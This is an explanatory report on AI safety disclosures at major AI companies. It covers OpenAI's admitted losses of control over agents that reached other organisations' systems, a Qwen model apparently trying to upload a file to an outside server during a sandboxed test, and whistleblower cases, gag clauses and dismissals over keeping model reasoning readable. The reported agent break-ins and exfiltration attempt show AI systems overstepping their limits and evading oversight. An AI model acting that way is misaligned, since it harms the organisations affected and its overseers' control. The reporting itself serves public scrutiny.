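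California got OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control, and the public learned of the admission on 16 November from the state's lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the admission as recent and warns that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". According to the state, the figure is higher than any that OpenAI had published or outside researchers had found. OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the big AI developers had found.

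### The incidents nobody has found

The table lists only incidents that someone noticed and then made public. It omits most of those OpenAI has noticed. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), but the table names only a handful of them. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, counted four Australian government bodies among the recipients, and according to newmoney, the New South Wales website was the sixth Australian government site to get a notice. OpenAI expects to send more notices.

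OpenAI says it prefers to warn an organisation when its models' activity points to a possible weakness, even if the information they reached may have been public. This policy is sensible, but it means that counting notices would overstate the number of break-ins by agents. OpenAI sends the notices privately and plans to publish only broader findings, so the public will mostly learn of a particular case only if the recipient discloses it.

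How an incident comes to light also depends on its type. Both cases that outside researchers found had left traces on the open internet. A break-in on a private server is visible only to its owner and perhaps to the developer. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, was unusually well placed to notice one, while a small charity or a town council might never find out.

Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents both had missed. Suppose a company knows of 80 incidents and outsiders find ten. If eight of those ten are on the company's list, the list probably includes about 80% of all incidents, so the total is about 100. If only two are on the list, the total is probably closer to 400. Both estimates would probably be too low, because both searches are likely to find the most obvious incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this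 calculation properly without the company's full list.

The sample also makes OpenAI look worse relative to companies that have searched less. OpenAI accounts for nine of the 14 incidents, but it has faced the most scrutiny since July and is paying for a very large search of its own records. A developer that had never searched would appear to have had no incidents. Occasionally, another company reports an incident involving a competitor's model. According to The Vanguard USA, Cohere, a rival of Alibaba, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

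## What have insiders revealed that companies had not disclosed?

Outsiders discovered some of the agent incidents of 2026 because the agents had left traces on other people's systems. When executives turn down their own safety team's request for computing power, the only traces are inside the company, so the public usually finds out only if an insider talks. In the seven cases below, insiders described four kinds of things that companies had not disclosed: broken promises, known risks, unpublished rules, and decisions kept from their own board or staff.

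| Kind of gap | Case | Who revealed it | Best support for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not kept | OpenAI: computing power for safety research (2024) | About six unnamed people | Public posts by a leader of the team |
| Known risk not published | Microsoft: image generator (2024) | A named engineer | Users could repeat his tests |
| Known risk not published | OpenAI: shorter safety tests (2025) | Eight unnamed people | An external evaluator |
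| Known risk not published | xAI: Grok's sexual content (2025–26) | Dozens of current and former workers | Internal documents |
| Rule never made public | Meta: chatbots and children (2025) | An unnamed employee | Meta confirmed the document |
| Decision kept from the board | OpenAI: safety processes and other matters (2024) | Former directors | Sworn testimony |
| Decision kept from staff | Google: Pentagon contract (2026) | A named researcher | His own first-hand account |

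### A promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

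By May 2024 both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. According to these people, the team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and executives routinely rejected its flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals.

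Leike supported part of this under his own name. After resigning, he posted that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no figure. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because one source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth. Falling far short of 20 units in the first year would break the promise only on the first reading. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count compute it gave to other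 teams. Because the promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If capacity doubled every year, 20 units would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

The refusals are therefore better evidence than the percentage. OpenAI might be able to defend its wording, but few readers of the announcement would have expected executives to keep turning down the new team's requests, or to close the team within a year.

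OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already answered Leike's posts by thanking him and saying the company relied more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI moved the team's remaining 25 or so staff to other groups and set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were still at the company in August. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams, so the research did not end with the loss of the Superalignment team.

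### Risks that the companies knew about

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found he could bypass the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. The tool would then make violent or sexualised images. Microsoft was offering it to the public without the warnings that Jones thought users needed.

Jones reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI, and he did. In December he also posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. According to Fortune (2024), he later wrote to Microsoft's board that a manager had told him the legal team "demanded that I delete the post, which I reluctantly did". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders find lawyers and other support, writes in a study of his case that he kept following up without getting a response from either company, and then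 went to senators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board.

Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could have tried the same prompts and seen the images, but outsiders could not have found out that Microsoft had known about them for months. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes Jones's letter to the FTC, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had "refused that recommendation". He also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft can't easily argue that nobody knew how to prevent them.

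Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem, according to AIWI. Jones was still working at Microsoft in March 2026.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, including one who had tested its o3 model, told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. The risk was that testers might miss something. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which summarises the report, they also said that testers had worked on earlier versions of the models than the ones OpenAI released. A reader of a system card would naturally assume that its safety results describe the model on sale.

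A shorter schedule doesn't necessarily make testing worse, since automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks. But OpenAI had reason to be careful, because testers in a previous six-month evaluation had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testing an earlier version is harder to excuse, because further training can change what a model can do. The external evaluator METR corroborated the account. AIWI's entry includes no reply from OpenAI. The results it lists include a debate about the company's safety framework and scrutiny from Congress, but no return to longer tests.

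In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who reviewed and labelled data told Business Insider that users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. American companies report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In 2024, other companies sent the centre 67,000 reports connected with AI. xAI sent none, which, before the workers spoke, could have meant that it had nothing to report.

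In February 2026, more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X went further and gave the Washington Post internal documents. They said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could be used to make abuse material, and that the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. AIWI's summary doesn't give the year in which the workers in the first story saw the material, so their accounts can't prove that xAI should have filed reports in 2024. But together with the warnings, they make it very hard to believe that managers were unaware of the risk.

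AIWI records no reply from xAI to either story. French police raided xAI's offices days after the second story, and AIWI lists the raid as a consequence of it. That link is doubtful, because AIWI also says the September report set off a criminal investigation in France, so the police may well have planned the raid before the Post published.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, an anonymous Meta employee revealed through Reuters the company's detailed rules for staff on what its chatbots could say, which Meta had never made public. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the 200-page document. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce some racist content in hypothetical cases, and give false medical information if they included a disclaimer.

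The document showed that the people responsible for Meta's chatbots had considered flirtatious conversations with children and decided to allow them. Without it, an outsider could have posed as a child and recorded a chatbot flirting, but Meta could have called the conversation a malfunction, as companies often do when a model misbehaves.

Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Of the seven cases, this is the one in which the company most clearly conceded the central fact, and probably the one in which disclosure did most to change a company's conduct. AIWI reports that Meta overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers, that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and that the Senate and the FTC both opened inquiries. Changing a written rule is also far easier than, say, setting aside a fifth of a company's computing power. But the revised rules are still internal,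 so outsiders would need another insider or extensive testing to learn whether the chatbots now follow them.

### What OpenAI's board did not know

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for overseeing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave little public explanation, and he returned within days after staff rebelled. In a 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, gave several examples of what he had not told the board.

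*Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes Toner as saying that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She says Altman also hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Her most serious example for safety is that he gave the board inaccurate information several times about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked.

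Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* also gives his summary of an independent review of the dismissal, which found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Toner complained about Altman's statements to the board, which are not on that list, so her account and the review's finding, as Taylor described it, could both be correct.

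Some of Toner's examples are stronger than others. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter but doubts that this shows misconduct. The underlying model had been available since March 2022, nobody had foreseen how popular the chatbot would be, and no known rule required Altman to tell the board first. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to her allegation that the board was given inaccurate information about safety processes, because inaccurate information misleads a board whether or not anyone had a duty to provide it.

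More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At least one of them had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. At the trial in May 2026, jurors heard from Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). They also heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who said that Altman had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

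According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The other witnesses' testimony leaves little doubt that senior people at OpenAI sincerely believed he had misled them. It is weaker evidence for any single example, because their accounts are not fully independent. The witnesses had shared their concerns in 2023, and the directors had read Sutskever's memo. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also describes how Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility, which was in their client's interest.

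Two accounts of the release of GPT-4 Turbo differ over what Altman said and to whom. AIWI, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Altman told the board the legal department had approved the release, and that the lawyer concerned denied it. In court, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness testified that no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the facts presented by Musk's lawyer were true (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). An outsider would need the original messages to decide between the two accounts.

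The directors who had complained, Toner, Sutskever and McCauley, all lost their seats after Altman came back. The case also limits how much weight outsiders can give to company statements about oversight. A company may say in good faith that its board reviewed a safety decision, but if executives gave the board wrong information, the review is much weaker than it sounds.

### Google's contract with the Pentagon

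Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 9 June 2026, accuses Google of breaking promises, some of which it had made publicly and retreated from publicly. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 the company removed both prohibitions in a post that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote. But he said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles".

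In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes what happened inside the company the following year, when the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to allow "all lawful use" of their models. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms to restrict autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and the senior staff never replied to him. Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner learned of it from a group chat and says the company never announced it internally.

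Turner has first-hand knowledge of the proposal, the silence that followed and how he heard the news. His evidence about the contract is weaker because it is classified. He writes that it "reportedly" has fewer restrictions than OpenAI's, and concludes that employees who objected won no binding concessions. He also says he is "comfortable guessing" that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign over it. The essay gives only Turner's side, and Google might have had reasons for rejecting his terms that it could not discuss with him.

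The contract did not violate Google's AI principles as they stood in 2026, because the company had already removed the relevant parts. But the contract has no restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's 2018 pledge not to support them. Hassabis and Dean had also signed that pledge personally.

Turner's essay describes no change at Google as a result of his campaign. He now thinks society can't rely on principled employees to stand firm, and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

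### How insiders got the information out

AIWI's *Case Studies* is a larger collection of six cases with publicly identified whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous sources. Besides Jones, the named cases involve Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 open letter, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla.

AIWI lists an internal report as the first step in four of the six named cases. It lists only outside channels for Haugen and the open letter, although when it announced the collection it said, without noting any exceptions, that insiders tried internal channels first. All six cases became public, and in five the insiders also went to the authorities.

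The 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, all reached the public through journalists, so the press was the first known outside channel in at least 16 of the 22 cases. It wasn't always the insiders' first choice, since xAI's safety teams had warned their managers well before the Washington Post heard about it. It's unclear from most of AIWI's other anonymous entries whether anyone had complained internally.

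These figures can't show how often insiders turn to the press. AIWI used public sources to find more than 70 cases and selected those about AI safety or leading AI companies. It would have missed anyone who told a regulator in confidence or persuaded a manager to fix the problem. The label "insider" also covers people outside the companies. At least three of the anonymous cases rely mainly on Pentagon officials or other government employees, and another relies mostly on leaders of nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

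The same selection makes speaking up look more effective than it probably is. AIWI says all six named cases had some impact on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as impact, and a case without scrutiny would probably not enter the collection. Suppose 100 insiders each raise a concern, journalists report 20 of the concerns, and 18 of those lead to some change. If the other 80 achieve nothing, a collection based on press reports will show a 90% success rate, when the true rate is 18%. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact the companies.

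The collection is also a poor guide to which company hides the most. Going by the titles on AIWI's list, seven of the anonymous cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, though AIWI's summary lists six for OpenAI and five for xAI. As with the agent incidents, OpenAI's large share partly reflects how closely outsiders watch it, and any company is easier to report on when it has many unhappy former employees.

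### The resignations of 2026

Some people who resign in public reveal facts about their employer, as Turner did, while others mainly give their opinion of the risks. In February 2026, several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week of each other and warned of risks when they left (Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*).

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he mostly offered his judgement of the company and of OpenAI, his previous employer. He had spent three years researching how to train models at the two companies, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".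 These are his impressions of his colleagues, and he did not accuse either company of concealing a particular incident or test result.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then added more specific claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That opinion is not very unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, and he was in a very good position to know. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, which an outsider could not have observed.

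None of this surprised people who worked in the industry. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times. But this disclosure had a larger effect than most of those described above. Within days, employees at several companies were urging executives to pause development, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and members of Congress from both parties wanted investigations. Coxon was probably not the only cause. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many researchers, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow down automated AI development.

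## What keeps insiders from speaking?

Jacob Coxon criticised Anthropic under his own name as he resigned. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts meant that a former employee who publicly criticised the company could lose a stake in it worth millions of dollars. Such contracts are the best-documented reason insiders stay silent, because an insider can show one to a journalist. Fear of dismissal leaves less of a record, and outsiders often can't establish why a company dismissed someone.

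A *non-disparagement clause* is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, sometimes after employment ends. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing the company's information, whether or not it is unflattering. A former employee could break a non-disparagement clause just by publicly agreeing with a critical newspaper article.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that an employee earns in instalments. Once an instalment has *vested*, it normally belongs to the employee even after they leave. But OpenAI's departure papers said that departing employees had to sign another agreement within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In its first report, on 17 May 2024, Vox wrote that this agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation (reproduced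 in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Employers often offer severance pay in exchange for silence, and departing employees who would rather speak can turn the money down. OpenAI offered departing employees nothing extra and threatened to withhold what they had already earned unless they agreed to stay silent. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

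The secrecy of the terms also made former employees' silence misleading. Suppose ten researchers leave a company and none of them criticises it. If they are free to speak, their silence is mildly good news about the company. But if all ten have signed a secret agreement not to criticise it, their silence isn't evidence either way, and outsiders will still take it as good news because they don't know about the agreement.

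OpenAI's exit terms became public partly because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign them. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He later wrote that he and his wife had decided, after much thought, that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values that equity at nearly $2 million.

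Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the apology Sam Altman posted the day after Vox's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents signed by several senior executives. Altman himself had signed documents in April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and, according to Vox, gave the company near-arbitrary power over that equity. His signature shows that he had a chance to find out what departing employees were being told, but it doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many long legal documents.

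OpenAI reversed its policy within days. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes CNBC's report of a memo in which the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. A spokesperson also said OpenAI would remove the clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but we can learn little from that about how well the threat worked, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys.

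The reversal did not settle whether staff could take confidential information to the authorities. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators, led by Brian Schatz, also asked Altman about the agreements.

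Some staff remained cautious after the reversal. The June 2024 open letter on the right to warn had 13 signatories, including four who still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" still blocked them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

More than two years later, a similar ban became public at Google DeepMind in Britain. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned because the American and Israeli armed forces were increasingly using Google's technology. She said her contract, in principle, barred her for life from criticising the company. Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reports that she broke the restriction because she thought the public should know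 what the company was doing.

On the same day, Andreas Kirsch published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left Google earlier in October over its military work. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch said he had objected to it in a formal protected disclosure in September, but nothing had changed.

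Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. OpenAI had presented its terms to people who were leaving and might already have had something to say. Google's staff accepted theirs while employed there, and some had evidently forgotten the clause or never noticed it. The clause can't have deterred those people before October, but it could afterwards.

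Google first responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires. New employees may therefore criticise Google once they leave, but not while they work there. The change does not apply to existing contracts, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* also quotes Google as saying it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

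Employees want Google to delete the lifelong ban from the contracts they have already signed. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that when an employer promises not to apply a term, the term is still in the contract. Managers can change their minds, most likely when the criticism is most damaging. An employee deciding whether to speak also has to rely on an internal message they may lose access to after leaving. In 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson promised to release former employees from the obligation itself, which is a stronger commitment than Google has made.

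British law voids such a clause to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, but an employee who reads only the contract won't learn this. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Washington Post. The company may have reused a standard term without thinking about AI safety. Either way, an employee who wants to be sure of their rights has to consult a lawyer before speaking.

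### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after a dispute over how to design AI models. Current reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps in a "chain of thought", which staff can read to see what a model is planning. Other designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of being able to read a model's written reasoning, and in 2026 they argued inside OpenAI against designs that would hide it.

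Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and wrote a similar proposal by August. He says he shared his version with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

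On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in several employees and asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal.

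The researchers say they got no written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Their accounts in the table come from the Journal's report, posts that The Indian Express reproduces, and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
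|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details first | The same comment on Signal |
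| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed. They denied being the source for The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models.

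OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it did not see this as one. The company has described the misconduct only in general terms. Its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". By late October it was referring to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but it had not given details in public.

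Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. They disagree about whether this broke a rule that anyone enforced, and about whether any of the three passed on secrets. OpenAI has published no evidence that they did. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt told the Journal he was not the source of any leak to The Information.

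The researchers have not published proof of their account either, though much of it should have left records at OpenAI. OpenAI can check whether Wang made the requests to the IT department and whether Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt, but outsiders can't. The Signal messages that have disappeared can't be used to establish whether their senders did anything wrong, and even OpenAI may not know what they contained.

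On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could decline because members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas. From January, when Democrats take control of the House, its committees could compel an answer.

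### Two earlier disputes

Other OpenAI researchers had lost their jobs over alleged leaks before Korbak and his colleagues did. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

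Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep its secrets from foreign spies, especially China's. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. Investigators later went through his communications. The leak they cited was a brainstorming document on preparing for advanced AI. He had removed anything confidential and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI objected in particular to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although the company had already published a similar timetable.

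Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also told him that it was dismissing him rather than warning him because of the security memo. If that is accurate, the company punished him more severely for the leak than it otherwise would have because he had gone to the board, which would be retaliation even if the leak was real. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, which contradicts him. Izmailov's dismissal gives OpenAI's version some support, since Aschenbrenner's memo doesn't obviously explain it.

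In the other dispute, which did not involve a leak, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, the company said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the allegation.

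The company's reason in this case is unrelated to anything she said about the product, which makes it easier to investigate separately. An investigator could ask whether the male employee complained, whether he did so before she objected to the launch, and what happened to other managers after similar complaints. OpenAI could answer these questions without revealing technical secrets. But complaints about colleagues are usually private, so the public is unlikely to learn the answers unless the case reaches a court.

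### Why enforcement and retaliation look alike

A company that enforces its confidentiality rules fairly may still dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers, because their work involves talking to outsiders. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees work with outside safety groups, and in a given year 5% of them seriously mishandle secrets, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. If the company catches and dismisses every offender, it will dismiss five of the 100 and about five of the other 4,900. About half of the dismissals will then come from 2% of the staff, and many of those dismissed will have criticised the company, even though it never considered their criticism.

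A company that wants to punish a critic can usually find a rule the critic has actually broken. Suppose it has five minor rules, such as a ban on unapproved messaging apps, and 30% of employees have broken each one. If the breaches are independent, about 17% of employees (0.7^5) have broken none, so the company could find a breach by about five in six critics. Proof that a dismissed critic broke a rule therefore doesn't show that the company dismissed them for breaking it.

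Companies also have reasons to say little. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. An employer that publishes accusations against a former employee may face a defamation suit, and it can't describe a leaked secret without spreading it further. A former employee with a good defence may also be unable to publish it, because the messages that would clear them could contain confidential information.

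Some facts would help to tell the two apart, and few of them are public for the October dismissals.

| Question | Points to enforcement | Points to retaliation | What is public about October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a rule? | It was in writing before the conduct | The company wrote or reinterpreted it afterwards | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the letter says staff were developing procedures during the Hugging Face investigation |
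| What happened to others who did the same? | They lost their jobs too | They kept their jobs | Investigators questioned other employees; what they found is unknown |
| Why did the inquiry begin? | A leak or a security alert | A complaint about someone's criticism | A news article about Astra |
| Who made the decision? | People the employee had not criticised | People the employee had criticised | Unknown |
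| Did the reasons stay the same? | The company gave them in writing and kept to them | They changed, or nobody wrote them down | The researchers say they got nothing in writing |
| How secret was the information? | Its release would do real damage | It was public or trivial | OpenAI has not described it |

How OpenAI treated other employees is probably the most informative evidence. Its account becomes much more believable if it dismissed everyone who discussed work on Signal with disappearing messages, while the researchers' account does if dozens of engineers did the same and kept their jobs. Korbak says the practice is standard in Silicon Valley, so OpenAI could probably find out quickly how it treated others who did this. An outsider would need access to personnel files and phones across the company.

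OpenAI does have some evidence on its side. The Information's article gave it a reason to investigate that was unrelated to punishing critics. People also evidently didn't lose their jobs for criticism alone. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on slowing down AI, and Korbak had earlier posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. But the three had done much more than sign a petition. They were closely involved in two efforts that could constrain the company, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the campaign for an industry-wide limit on opaque designs.

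A finding for either side might also be too simple. After the Journal's report, Balesni said part of him wished that the cause had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could easily have mistaken privacy settings for signs of guilt, without any executive intending to punish anyone. A colleague deciding whether to talk to an auditor would fear such an error about as much as retaliation.

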